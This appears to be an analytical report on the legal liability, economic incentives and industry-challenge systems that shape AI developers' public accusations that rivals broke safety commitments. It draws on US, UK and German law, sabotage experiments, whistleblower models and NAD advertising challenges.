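A developer that accuses a rival publicly, such as in a blog post or sales presentation, has much less legal protection than it would if it made the accusation to a regulator or in court. In the United States, the accused company can sue for defamation, trade libel or false advertising. It generally has to prove the accusation was false. For defamation and trade libel, a well-known company usually also has to prove that the accuser knew the accusation was false or seriously doubted it was true.

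### The three claims

Defamation law protects a company's reputation. Trade libel, also called commercial disparagement, covers financial losses caused by false statements about a company's products or business. The federal Lanham Act prohibits false advertising, including false statements about another company's products or commercial activities. Saying that a chatbot fails a security test disparages the product, while saying that its maker lied about the result attacks the company's honesty. An accusation that a company broke its safety promises often does both.

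| | Defamation | Trade libel | False advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | False statement of fact that harms the target's reputation | False statement of fact that disparages its products or business | False or misleading statement of fact that would matter to buyers |
| Audience | Any third party | Any third party | The relevant buying public, through advertising or promotion |
| Who must prove falsity | The target, at least on matters of public concern | The target | The target |
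| Fault | Actual malice if the target is a public figure; otherwise usually negligence | Usually knowledge that the statement was false, or recklessness | None needed for liability |
| Loss | Harm to reputation, which courts sometimes presume | Specific financial loss, such as a lost contract | Lost sales or goodwill caused by the statement |

Defamation law varies by state. In North Carolina, according to *We need federal anti-SLAPP law* (Tushnet, 2026), the plaintiff must show that the defendant made a false and defamatory statement about them to a third party, and that it injured their reputation. A leading AI developer would probably count as a public figure in a dispute about its own safety practices, because it publishes frameworks and lobbies on the subject. It would then also have to prove actual malice.

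A company may have one of these claims without the others. Tushnet reported a Virginia decision from February 2025 that let LLT Management sue over a scientific article for trade libel, but not under the Lanham Act. The researchers who wrote the article also testified as expert witnesses.

### Actual malice

Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) and later cases, a public figure suing for defamation must prove actual malice, which means showing by clear and convincing evidence that the speaker knew the statement was false or published it despite serious doubts about its truth. Neither carelessness nor dislike of the target is enough. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to revisit this rule when it rejected Alan Dershowitz's appeal in a $300 million suit against CNN, according to Law360's *High Court Rejects Dershowitz's Appeal To Revive CNN Suit*.

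A competitive motive does not establish actual malice either, though a jury may consider it. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), an Ohio newspaper competing fiercely with a larger one printed a woman's claim that a candidate for judge had used dirty tricks. Its reporters never interviewed her sister, who could have confirmed or denied the story, and nobody at the paper listened to a tape the candidate had supplied. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the newspaper because the jury could reasonably conclude that the paper had deliberately avoided the truth.

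Short of that, failing to investigate is not reckless by itself. A developer that repeats an insider's story without asking questions may therefore face less legal risk than one that investigates, finds test logs contradicting the story and publishes it anyway.

### When an accusation counts as advertising

A company can be liable under the Lanham Act even for an honest mistake, but the Act only covers commercial advertising or promotion. In July the Tenth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, considered what counts as commercial advertising or promotion. In that case, KetoNatural accuses Hill's, one of three companies that dominate traditional pet food, of falsely linking grain-free and boutique diets to heart disease in dogs.

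Hill's had warned about such diets on its website and linked to a veterinarian's blog post about them. The court held that the warning and the linked post could both count as promotion for Hill's, even without naming its products, because they steered buyers away from the alternatives. The blog post was not commercial speech when considered apart from the Hill's website. KetoNatural had alleged that Hill's funded the veterinarians' research, but not that it paid them to make the claims. Alleging that Hill's funded a nonprofit and influenced its executive decisions was also not enough. The court had to assume that KetoNatural's factual allegations were true, so it did not decide whether Hill's had misled anyone.

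By this reasoning, a developer that links to a whistleblower's post from its sales page could be liable for false advertising even though the whistleblower is not. A developer that secretly funds a critic would be safer. The law therefore gives companies some reason to use front groups, though not if they pay for particular statements. The Tenth Circuit distinguished an earlier case about a supplement guide that allegedly had a hidden marketing deal with a company whose ratings it inflated.

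Other judges have been less willing to treat a competitor's criticism as advertising. Tushnet (2026), in *Instagram disparagement by alleged competitor isn’t commercial speech*, described a ruling that posts by an alleged competitor fell outside the Act because they did not promote the competitor's own service. Tushnet disliked that reasoning. It seems too narrow in a market with few sellers, where driving customers away from one company sends many of them to the others.

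### Proving the loss

In the Tenth Circuit case *Kesters Merchandising Display International, Inc. v. SurfaceQuest, Inc* (2026), Kesters, a manufacturer of lightweight building materials, lost even though the judges were willing to assume that a competitor's advertisements were false. Kesters blamed the advertisements for its failure to win a contract with a store, Hy-Vee, but it had no evidence that Hy-Vee had seen them or that the competitor had won the contract.

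Courts may presume a loss if the two companies are the only significant sellers in their market. The Tenth Circuit (2023) upheld such a presumption in a dispute between sellers of nutritional supplements, along with an award of the defendant's profits and legal fees. The market for advanced AI models has several large sellers, so an accused developer would probably have to show which customers it lost and why. Timing alone may not persuade a judge. In the Instagram case, sixteen customers cancelled appointments in the three weeks after the first post, instead of the usual one or so a week, and the court still called the connection speculative.

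A target need not compete directly with its accuser to sue. In *Lexmark Intern. v. Static Control*, the U.S. Supreme Court let a company that made components for refilled printer cartridges sue a printer manufacturer over alleged disparagement. A firm that sells safety tests to AI developers could similarly sue a developer that called its tests fraudulent, if the statement was false and appeared in advertising.

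### One accusation in three wordings

Suppose that Company A, on the sales page for its AI model, discusses a biological weapons test that Company B promised in its safety framework. B did run the test, but its records are confidential.

A's claim that B "skipped the test" is a statement of fact, which B can disprove with its records. If California's SB 53 covers B, the claim also accuses B of breaking the law, which makes it more damaging. A might still have a defence if B ran a much shorter version of the test or finished it only after releasing the model, because defamation law tolerates small inaccuracies if the main point is true. Under the Lanham Act, a statement must be unambiguous to be literally false, and people could reasonably disagree about whether shortening a test counts as skipping it. B would then need evidence that the wording misled customers.

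**"Former staff say they skipped the test"** is still an accusation against B. Someone who repeats a defamatory claim is generally as liable as if they had made it themselves, so A cannot win just by proving that former staff said this. The attribution helps A mainly on the question of fault. If two engineers who worked on B's tests told A the same story, B would struggle to show that A had serious doubts about it. B would find that much easier if A had paid for the story or knew that one of the engineers had since retracted it. The wording would also exaggerate the evidence if the "staff" were one person repeating office gossip.

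People who share posts online have more legal protection. Section 230, a federal statute, generally protects users from defamation claims for reposting someone else's words, as California's Supreme Court held in 2006. It would not protect A's own summary of the post or a post that A helped write.

**"We think their testing is inadequate"** is usually a protected opinion, because people disagree about how much testing is adequate and no record can settle the question. The words "we think" add little protection. The Supreme Court held in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a speaker can't avoid liability for a factual accusation by presenting it as a belief. A would be safest listing the tests B has published and explaining what is missing, so that readers could judge for themselves. If A hinted that it had seen B's internal results, readers could reasonably take the statement as a claim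 about what those results showed.

Technical criticism can fall between fact and opinion. In the North Carolina case that Tushnet discussed, the company behind the sweetener Splenda sued a scientist over her statements about her research. The court observed that scientific conclusions "do not fit easily into the fact-opinion paradigm", and the scientist won. But a company that cites research in its advertising has less freedom. If A wrote that studies proved B's testing inadequate, B could win by showing that the studies were too unreliable to support that conclusion or did not support it.

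The speaker matters as much as the wording:

| Wording | Company A, on its sales page | A journalist | A former engineer at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "They skipped the test" | All three claims are possible | Defamation or trade libel, if B can prove the necessary fault | The same, but someone who worked on the test cannot easily call a false account an honest mistake |
| "Former staff say they skipped the test" | Credible sources help against defamation and trade libel, but less against false advertising | Safer if the journalist checked the story and included B's denial | Little help if the engineer is the only source |
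| "We think their testing is inadequate" | Low risk unless it implies hidden facts | Low risk | Readers are more likely to assume inside knowledge; the engineer may also have broken a contract |

### Statements to officials and California's anti-SLAPP law

Company A would face much less risk if it made its accusation in court or to an official. California's litigation privilege blocks most claims over such statements, even malicious ones, and the antitrust immunity for petitions gives separate protection. Since 2021 the privilege has not covered people who report someone to a law enforcement agency knowing the report is false, or with reckless disregard for the truth. Company A may also accurately describe its court filing to a newspaper, but new accusations in the interview would not have the same protection.

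California also has a law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which people bring to punish or silence critics. The law lets a defendant ask a judge to dismiss a weak case early. As the California Court of Appeal explained in *Xu v. Huang* (2021), the defendant must first show that the lawsuit arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue, and the plaintiff must then show a reasonable probability of winning. A defendant who succeeds normally recovers legal fees, so the law particularly helps critics who could not afford a trial.

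Companies often cannot use the protection of California's anti-SLAPP law when they have criticised a competitor. The California Legislature's *Code of Civil Procedure Section 425.17* (2023) removes that protection from businesses that make factual claims about their own or a competitor's products or operations to win sales, if the audience includes customers or people likely to influence them. The exemption applies even if the statement concerns an important public issue, so an AI developer could not avoid it by arguing that everyone has an interest in AI safety.

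In *Xu v. Huang*, an insurance executive had allegedly told a competitor's agents and one of its clients that the competitor's chief executive forged documents and cheated customers. The trial judge dismissed the case, reasoning that consumers needed such information. The California Court of Appeal reversed because the executive had allegedly made the claims privately to take business from a competitor. In a similar ruling, a judge refused to dismiss a case against a man whose texts to a rival's customers included a false claim of an FBI investigation, according to Daily Journal's *Business rival's disparaging texts deemed commercial speech, judge rules* (2025). Such rulings do not make the speaker liable, but the case continues and the legal bills grow.

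Neurelis sued its competitor Aquestive, alleging a campaign to stop the FDA from approving Neurelis's seizure drug. The court allowed claims over some of Aquestive's statements but protected its petitioning of the agency, according to Justia's *Neurelis, Inc. v. Aquestive Therapeutics, Inc*. Tushnet (2021) explained that Aquestive's statements to investors fell under the exemption from anti-SLAPP protection because investors could help it bring its product to market first. An AI developer could lose that protection for the same reason if it told investors before a share offering that a rival had skipped its tests.

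The exemption does not cover journalists gathering information for the public, and it would not normally cover a former engineer who isn't selling anything. Both can therefore ask for early dismissal of a defamation claim over a statement that might keep Company A in court for years if the company made it. They still have to defend what they said if the developer suing them shows it would probably win. Richard Jacobs's former colleagues sued him for libel over allegations he later retracted.

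### The United Kingdom and Germany

In England and Wales, a company suing for defamation must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. If it does, the accuser must prove that the accusation was substantially true or rely on another defence, such as honest opinion or publication in the public interest. Malicious falsehood, the closest equivalent of trade libel, requires the company to prove that the statement was false and malicious. The company does not always have to prove actual loss, but the UK Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a claimant who suffered none could recover only nominal damages.

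German law is especially strict when the accuser is a competitor. The Act against Unfair Competition prohibits a business from spreading damaging factual claims about a competitor unless they are demonstrably true. Company A would have to prove that B skipped the test, even if B held most of the evidence. B could get an injunction without showing that A was careless or dishonest. The Act also prohibits denigrating a competitor, so even a true statement or an opinion can be unlawful if A expresses it abusively. A journalist who independently reported the same accusation would normally fall under other laws, which give more weight to press freedom.

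### Lawsuits between AI developers

No AI developer appears to have sued another for defamation, trade libel or false advertising over a safety accusation in 2025 or 2026, and there is no well-documented threat to do so. The closest case is OpenAI's countersuit over Elon Musk's media attacks and takeover bid, but there OpenAI alleges unfair competition and interference with business relationships, according to The A.V. Club's *OpenAI countersues Elon Musk*.

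Developers accuse one another of dishonesty. In February 2026 Anthropic ran a Super Bowl commercial poking fun at OpenAI, which was testing advertisements in ChatGPT. Sam Altman called the commercial "dishonest", according to Axios' *AI infighting hits a boiling point* (2026). Because the commercial was advertising, OpenAI could have considered a Lanham Act claim, but it does not appear to have sued. It would have had to identify a false statement of fact in the commercial and prove that it lost business as a result.

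A developer's chatbot could also generate a false accusation against a rival. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over allegedly defamatory statements generated by its AI tools. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) examines Starbuck's unusual theory for proving actual malice, which involves chatbot output that allegedly incriminates Google. If Company A's chatbot generated a claim that B had skipped a test, B would similarly have to show what people at A knew.

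### Does liability deter the right claims?

A true accusation can be impossible to prove, especially if the accused holds the records. An example with invented numbers shows why the burden of proof matters. Suppose defending a lawsuit costs an accuser $2 million and losing costs another $10 million. A truthful accuser can prove the claim half the time. A liar can never prove it, but the developer can show that the lie was deliberate only 30 per cent of the time.

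| Rule | Expected cost of a true claim | Expected cost of a lie |
|---|---|---|
| The accuser must prove truth | $7 million | $12 million |
| The developer must prove a deliberate falsehood | $2 million | $5 million |

An accuser that expected to gain $4 million from publishing would stay silent under the first rule whether or not the claim was true. Under the second, which resembles American defamation law for public figures, it would publish a true claim but not a lie. If it expected to gain $6 million, it would publish a lie too. The second rule therefore protects true claims much better, but it does not deter lies that are profitable enough.

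The example assumes that the developer always sues, but a developer that skipped its test has a strong reason not to, because the accuser could demand its testing records and question its engineers under oath. A developer that ran the test can use its records to prove the accusation false, though it still has to prove that the accuser was at fault. American liability therefore probably deters false claims by rivals more than true ones, at least when the accuser can afford to litigate until the developer produces its records.

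That condition is much harder for an insider to meet. The scientist in the Splenda case won only at summary judgment, which usually comes after the two sides have exchanged evidence. Legal fees of $2 million could ruin an engineer even after a win, while a large developer could treat them as a publicity expense. Early dismissal reduces this difference in states that offer it, but the engineer cannot use it against the developer's claim for breach of a confidentiality agreement if the judge finds that claim likely to succeed.

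## Economic models and experiments on sabotage and false accusation

Legal liability is one of the risks an accusation creates for a developer. Economists have studied how people respond to such risks, mostly in employees who compete for a bonus or consider reporting their employer. They have found that competitors damage each other more when winning is worth more. Their models also show that a penalty large enough to stop a rival from lying can silence an honest insider.

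### Why a larger prize gap leads to more sabotage

Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, considered workers whose pay depends on how well they perform compared with their colleagues. Such a worker can get ahead by working harder or by making the others do worse. He concluded that some narrowing of pay gaps is efficient because it reduces uncooperative behaviour, even though the best workers may resent it.

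If the winner's prize exceeds the losers' prize by Δ, and one more unit of sabotage raises a worker's chance of winning by g, that unit is worth g × Δ to the worker. Sabotage also has drawbacks, such as the time it takes and the risk of discovery, and each further unit adds more of them than the last. The worker stops when the next unit's drawbacks would outweigh g × Δ. A larger prize gap raises the value of every unit without adding to its drawbacks, so the worker sabotages more.

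Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009), in *Sabotage in Tournaments*, put numbers on this for three workers competing for one prize. In their version s units of sabotage cost s²/20, so the next unit costs about s/10. Because luck can move a worker's output by up to 60 units either way, each unit of sabotage raises the chance of winning by 1/120. Setting the benefit equal to the cost gives:

Δ/120 = s/10, so s = Δ/12

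A gap of 48 leads each worker to choose 4 units of sabotage, and a gap of 192 leads to 16. Effort also rises, from 14 units to 56, but at the larger gap sabotage by a worker's two colleagues destroys 32 of those 56 units. Because all three workers sabotage equally, each still wins a third of the time and spends resources on sabotage without improving their chances.

For AI developers, the prize gap is the difference between leading the market and coming second, and an accusation is one way to damage a competitor. The comparison is imperfect because sabotage in these models always does harm, whereas an accusation may be true.

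### Sabotage in the laboratory

People hide sabotage at work, so most of the direct evidence comes from experiments. Harbring and Irlenbusch recruited 336 students in Germany and put them in groups of four. In each group, one student acted as the employer and chose how to divide the pay, and the other three competed over 30 rounds.

Each extra unit of the prize gap added 0.041 units of sabotage, about half the 0.083 that the model predicts. Students also chose 5.7 units of sabotage on average when everyone received the same fixed wage, although sabotage then cost them money and could not win them anything.

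Average sabotage was 9.5 units in the basic version of the experiment, where the instructions used neutral language and students chose "numbers". It fell to 7.1 when the instructions called it sabotage, though the statistical evidence for that drop is fairly weak. It fell to 4.4 when all four members of a group could send each other messages, partly because many groups settled on high, equal wages. The effect of the messages disappeared in the last round, when the students had no future cooperation to protect.

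The experiment in *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) comes closer to false accusation, because participants could misreport one another's work. In each of 20 sessions, eight students spent 30 minutes printing letters and addressing envelopes by hand. They then counted each other's envelopes and rated their quality from 0 to 1. A postal worker with no stake in the result later also counted and rated them.

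All the students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some sessions the most productive student also won $25. Either the experimenter alone decided who won, or the rivals' assessments counted too.

| Pay scheme | Envelopes completed | Adjusted for quality by the postal worker | Adjusted for quality by the other students |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| Bonus, experimenter decides | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
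| Bonus, rivals' assessments count | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When their assessments counted, the students credited their rivals with about two fewer envelopes than the postal worker did. A student who cared only about money would have reported zero for everyone. Only nine of roughly 280 counts were zero, but more than half were wrong. Students systematically undercounted only those who had completed more envelopes than they had, so the most productive students were hurt most.

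Ratings of quality were easier to distort than counts. Students rated the work of an equally productive rival about 0.19 lower than the postal worker did. For the same reason, a rival developer's opinion that someone's testing is inadequate probably deserves more suspicion than its claim that a particular test never took place.

The students also marked each other down when the experimenter alone chose the winner and they had nothing to gain. Carpenter and colleagues attribute this to an emotional response to competition. It accounts for almost half of the gap between the rivals' and the postal worker's assessments in the sessions with money at stake. A verifier that looks only for a financial motive could therefore miss a good deal of bias.

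The threat of unfair assessment also reduced students' output. Only 60 per cent of students expected an accurate count when their rivals' assessments mattered, and once the researchers accounted for these expectations, the fall in quality-adjusted output disappeared. If developers behave similarly, a company has less reason to do its safety work well when it expects rivals to misrepresent that work no matter what it does.

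Both experiments involved students and small sums of money. Participants in the envelope experiment risked no penalty for a false count, and nobody in either experiment accused anyone of wrongdoing. Carpenter and colleagues cite some evidence from outside the laboratory, a study of football which found that teams with more to gain from winning put more effort into both scoring and dirty play, with no net change in goals. But that study had to infer sabotage from signs such as yellow cards.

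### When a false accusation pays

A company that cares only about money will make a false accusation if:

p × G > c + d × F

Here p is the chance that people believe the accusation, and G is what the accuser gains if they do. Making the accusation costs c, and d is the chance that someone proves it false and the accuser pays a penalty F.

Suppose a false accusation earns the accuser 100 if it is believed, costs 5 to make, and has a 0.3 chance of being believed and a 0.5 chance of being detected as false. The accuser's expected gain is 30, or 25 after the cost. Since it pays the penalty only half the time, the penalty must exceed 50 to make the lie unprofitable. If the gain were 1,000, as it might be just before a large share offering, the penalty would have to exceed 590.

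A truthful accuser who fails to prove the case may face the same penalty. Suppose people believe a true accusation 60 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent of truthful accusers are wrongly punished for lying. An insider who reports a breach usually gains much less than a competitor, so the table gives the insider a gain of 20.

| Accuser | Gain if believed | Chance of belief | Cost | Chance of penalty | Penalty at which accusing stops paying |
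|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival, lying | 100 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Rival, truthful | 100 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.2 | 275 |
| Insider, lying | 20 | 0.3 | 5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Insider, truthful | 20 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.2 | 35 |

A penalty of 60 stops rivals from lying and leaves their true accusations profitable, but it also silences the honest insider, who stops reporting at 35. A penalty of 10 would deter a lying insider but not a lying rival. A uniform penalty therefore either fails to deter false claims by rivals or keeps honest insiders from reporting. Scaling the penalty to the accuser's stake can avoid both problems, provided the regime can detect when a rival is secretly paying the insider.

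Better detection also helps. If investigators exposed 90 per cent of false accusations instead of half, a penalty of 28 would deter the lying rival, and the honest insider would still come forward.

### Rewards and penalties for insiders

*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) presents a fuller model of this problem. A company decides whether to break the law, and an employee who sees what it does decides whether to report the company. An employee who reports receives a reward if the court convicts the company and pays a sanction if the court acquits it. The court sometimes convicts innocent companies and acquits guilty ones.

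The scheme works if the employee reports a guilty company but not an innocent one. This requires the ratio of the sanction to the reward to lie between two sets of odds:

odds of convicting an innocent company < sanction ÷ reward < odds of convicting a guilty company

Suppose a court convicts 80 per cent of guilty companies and 10 per cent of innocent ones. The odds of conviction are 4 to 1 for a guilty company and 1 to 9 for an innocent one. If the reward is $100,000, any sanction between about $11,000 and $400,000 will separate true reports from false ones. A less accurate court, which convicts 60 per cent of the guilty and 40 per cent of the innocent, narrows the range to between $67,000 and $150,000.

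Demanding stronger proof can deter truthful reports and lead to more lawbreaking. Suppose the sanction is $300,000 and the more accurate court becomes stricter, so that it convicts only 3 per cent of innocent companies but also only 70 per cent of guilty ones. A truthful employee then expects to lose money by reporting, so nobody reports, and in the model the company always breaks the law. Of the changes Buccirossi and colleagues considered, only making the court more accurate helped without any offsetting harm.

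Retaliation shrinks the range further. If the employee expects to lose $60,000 through a stalled career or an industry blacklist, the highest workable sanction with the original court falls from $400,000 to $100,000. If retaliation costs $80,000, no sanction is low enough to make coming forward worthwhile, and only a larger reward or better protection will change that.

These figures assume that an employee who loses the case is automatically punished. A more realistic version of the model adds a separate trial, and the employee pays only if a court finds that they lied. If that trial wrongly convicts 5 per cent of honest employees and there is no retaliation, the highest workable sanction rises from $400,000 to $8 million. A regime can therefore punish proven lies very harshly without deterring honest employees, as long as it does not treat every failed accusation as a lie.

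False reports can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the fine for a breach is $10 million. If employees report only guilty companies, breaking the law costs a company $8 million on average. If they report every company, an innocent one also pays $1 million on average, so breaking the law costs only $7 million more than obeying it.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) points out that the concern here is how often false reports succeed, not how many people make them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) received about 24,980 tips, complaints and referrals in its 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. The SEC pays only when a tip contributes to sanctions of more than $1 million, and many honest tips are too vague or too minor for that. Sorting all the tips takes staff, and critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people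 is far too small.

Rewards seem to bring out real information. Buccirossi and colleagues cite a study of large American companies in which employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in industries where whistleblowers could earn rewards, such as health care, and 14 per cent elsewhere. Those industries differ in other ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. The US agencies that run reward schemes say false claims have not been a major problem, though they have an interest in defending their programmes.

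Legal protection can attract false reports even without a reward. Lydia Mechtenberg, Gerd Muehlheusser and Andreas Roider studied whether unproductive employees might file false claims to delay their dismissal. Buccirossi and colleagues report that the three suggested it may be better to begin protection only after a court has ruled on the claim. They objected that the analysis assumes instant rulings and no punishment for fraudulent claims. Real cases take years, during which an unprotected employee could lose their job for telling the truth. That seems a serious problem for anyone who would have to report on an AI developer while still working there.

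An employee can also ask the company for money in return for silence. In the model, a guilty company will pay up to the fine it expects, and an innocent one will also pay something, because a court might wrongly convict it. This is another reason not to treat a settlement, such as Uber's with Richard Jacobs, as proof of the allegations. Buccirossi and colleagues also argue against making employees report internally before they can earn a reward, because this gives guilty managers a chance to buy the employees' silence.

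### Protecting an insider by inspecting at random

An insider's report may be impossible to verify, and the insider may be too frightened to make it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019), in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, studied what an authority can do when a wrongdoer threatens to retaliate against the insider if the authority intervenes. If inspectors come only after a report, the wrongdoer can infer from their visit that someone talked, so an authority that responds too reliably to reports can end up receiving none.

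The remedy is to make an inspection a less reliable sign of a report. Suppose a regulator inspects 20 per cent of unreported developers and 70 per cent of those that an insider has reported. Reporting now raises the risk of an inspection, and of the retaliation that follows, by 50 percentage points instead of 100. To keep employees quiet, a developer has to threaten a punishment twice as severe. It also has to carry out the threat after some random inspections, when it may be punishing employees who reported nothing.

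The drawback is that 30 per cent of reports, including some true ones, do not lead to an inspection. The regulator also cannot take an absence of reports as good news, since employees may have nothing to report or may be afraid to speak.

### What one accusation is worth

When breaches are rare, even an accuser that usually tells the truth can be wrong about most of the developers it accuses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 developers are in breach, and a rival accuses 60 per cent of the guilty and 20 per cent of the innocent. It makes 60 true accusations and 180 false ones, so only 25 per cent of the 240 accused developers are in breach.

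If a second rival investigates independently and is just as accurate, both rivals will accuse 36 of the 100 guilty developers and 36 of the 900 innocent ones, so a developer that both accuse has a 50 per cent chance of being in breach. The chance stays at 25 per cent if the second rival repeats what it heard from the first, or if both rely on the same leaked memo.

| What the verifier hears | Chance of a breach |
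|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10% |
| One rival accuses | 25% |
| Two rivals accuse, independently | 50% |
| Two rivals accuse, from the same source | 25% |
| Two rivals accuse, but the second copies the first half the time | 31% |
| One rival accuses, and another that investigated independently does not | 14% |

Even partial copying removes most of the value of a second accusation. If the second rival copies the first half of the time and otherwise judges for itself, its support raises the probability that a breach occurred from 25 to only 31 per cent. A verifier that cannot tell where each accusation came from should therefore give two accusations little more weight than one.

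The result also depends heavily on the base rate. If 30 per cent of developers were in breach, a single accusation would imply a 56 per cent chance of a breach instead of 25 per cent. Nobody knows what share of developers breach their AI safety commitments. A verifier could estimate it by checking some developers at random, which would also help to protect insiders.

Penalties change how strongly an accusation suggests guilt because they change who makes one. Suppose a penalty reduces accusations against innocent developers from 20 to 5 per cent, and accusations against guilty ones from 60 to 50 per cent. A single accusation then implies a 53 per cent chance of a breach, which is higher than the chance implied by two independent accusations without the penalty. However, the rival also stays silent about ten more of the 100 guilty developers.

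In these figures, each accuser's behaviour is fixed, but people may decide whether to speak by guessing what others will do. In *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, Pei and Strulovici (2018) examined how the number of potential accusers affects the credibility of their reports, and how unverifiable reports change the incentive to commit the offence. If ten witnesses each wait for someone else to go first, their reports are not independent, even if none of them has spoken to the others.

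### A few large developers that can retaliate

The leading AI developers are few, they compete year after year, and each can answer an accusation with one of its own. Lazear's central result should still hold, because a larger prize makes harming a rival more valuable. But we can't infer from the amount of sabotage in a student experiment how much to expect from companies with lawyers and public relations firms.

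The number of competitors also affects the incentive to accuse a rival, which neither experiment tested. A developer that exposes its only competitor gets the whole benefit. In a market of five, the accuser still bears the full burden of making the accusation but shares the accused developer's lost customers with three others. Each of the four may therefore prefer to let another developer make the accusation, or to pass the evidence quietly to a journalist.

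Repeated competition can discourage false accusations. In the earlier example, ignoring penalties, a false accusation was worth 25 to a rival and a true one was worth 55. Suppose either accusation starts a feud that costs the accuser 4 a year, starting the next year, and that the accuser values each year at 90 per cent of the year before. The feud has a total discounted cost of 36, so the rival makes only the true accusation.

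The same threat of retaliation can also keep real breaches from being reported. If the accused developer has evidence that its accuser has broken promises too, retaliation might cost the accuser 10 a year, or 90 in total, and even the true accusation is no longer profitable. Two developers that are both cutting corners therefore have the strongest reason not to accuse each other. Messages like those that reduced sabotage among the students could help companies agree to stay silent. A verifier should not treat silence between rivals as evidence that they are keeping their commitments.

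Such restraint depends on competitors caring about the future. It disappeared in the last round of Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment, and it could break down for a developer that is running out of money or expects to gain a permanent lead. Accusations may then be more numerous and less reliable.

The models of insider reporting apply to AI with some adjustments. Retaliation probably does more harm to an engineer who has only a handful of potential employers. Beri and Baker studied 30 well-known whistleblowers from other fields and found retaliation in at least 57 per cent of cases. They describe the AI industry as tight-knit. At least a third of the whistleblowers seemed to hold a grudge and at least 87 per cent seemed to have a moral motive, so many seemed to have both. All 30 had succeeded in exposing wrongdoing, so the sample can't show how often people with grudges make false reports.

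Random inspections also do less to hide a source in a small industry. If only five engineers know that a developer skipped a particular test, an inspector who asks about that test narrows the source to those five. The regulator would have to ask about the same test during its random inspections too.

The base-rate calculation applies to any number of companies, but independent accusations are harder to find when there are only a few. Developers hire one another's staff, share investors and talk to the same reporters, so two rivals may unknowingly be repeating the same former employee's claim. A verifier also sees too few accusations to learn quickly how reliable each rival is. If a developer accuses competitors twice a year, a verifier could need many years to tell whether it accuses 20 or 40 per cent of innocent companies.

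## Systems that run on competitors' complaints

Companies routinely report one another's misconduct in a few settings. In the United States, they challenge each other's advertisements at the National Advertising Division (NAD), an industry body, and sue each other under the False Claims Act for cheating the government. In many countries, members of price-fixing cartels confess and give evidence against their partners. The accusers nearly always have something to gain, so these systems rely on rules about cost, evidence and secrecy to separate good accusations from bad.

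### A challenge at the National Advertising Division

The advertising industry founded NAD in 1971, when it faced calls for government regulation. NAD is part of the nonprofit BBB National Programs and has no legal power over advertisers. Companies use it mainly as a quicker alternative to a false advertising lawsuit.

Suppose a phone company with annual revenue of $10 billion thinks a competitor has no basis for advertising its network as the fastest. To challenge the claim in a standard case in 2026, it would pay $50,400 under BBB National Programs' *Challenge Process*, or $40,320 if it belongs to the organisation's partner scheme. A company with revenue under $250 million pays $10,500, or $8,400 as a partner, and can ask for a waiver. Even the highest fee is trivial for a large company, so it does little to stop a determined rival.

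The rules on identity and evidence do more to screen complaints. Under BBB National Programs' *The Advertising Industry's Process of Voluntary Self-Regulation* (2025), a law firm cannot file for an unnamed client, and NAD tells the advertiser who the challenger is. If those rules had applied, Facebook's publicists could not have pitched their privacy story about Google without naming Facebook. The challenger must also list every claim it disputes. NAD can reject a complaint if it has too little merit, the claim is already before a court, or the subject is too technical for NAD to analyse.

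The advertiser then has 15 business days to supply evidence for its claim. The challenger does not have to prove the claim false, which it often could not do because the advertiser holds the test data. So if NAD finds that the phone company's competitor lacks support for "fastest network", the network may still be the fastest.

NAD will not consider any evidence that the challenger wants to hide from the advertiser. The advertiser may withhold trade secrets from the challenger, but it must give NAD the full data and give the challenger a detailed summary of its methods and results. This prevents a company from using a challenge to obtain a rival's secrets, but it also keeps the data from the challenger, who is best able to spot a flaw in it.

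Both sides agree to keep the case confidential while it is under way, and NAD may drop it if either side publicises it. After each side has replied once more and met NAD's staff, NAD has 20 business days to decide. The process takes about 14 weeks if everyone uses the full time allowed. NAD publishes the decision and names both companies, but neither may issue a press release about the decision or use it in advertising.

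An advertiser that loses can appeal to the National Advertising Review Board. A challenger needs permission to appeal and must show a substantial likelihood that the board would decide differently. A panel usually has three members from advertisers, one from an advertising agency and one from outside the industry. It excludes anyone whose employer sells a competing product. The panel reconsiders the case from scratch but accepts no new evidence. If an advertiser refuses to take part or to follow the decision, NAD refers it to a regulator, usually the FTC, and may report the advertisement to the platform that carried it.

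### How the challenges turn out

NAD handled 185 cases in 2025, including 42 that were still pending at the end of the year. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the outcomes for competitors' challenges and for the cases that NAD opened itself after monitoring the market:

| Outcome | Competitors' challenges | NAD's own cases |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising fully supported | 5 | 0 |
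| Partly supported, partly modified or discontinued | 19 | 7 |
| Modified or discontinued | 41 | 17 |
| Closed administratively | 12 | 7 |
| Compliance check, no referral | 19 | 1 |
| Referred to a government agency | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 106 | 34 |

Excluding the closures, compliance checks and referrals, the challenger got at least some of what it wanted in 60 of 65 cases (92 per cent). This suggests that competitors choose their targets about as well as NAD's own staff, who did not find the claims fully supported in any of 24 similar cases. The 92 per cent figure is not an estimate of how many advertisements mislead people, because challengers pick claims they expect to defeat, the advertiser has to supply the proof, and some advertisers drop a line rather than defend it.

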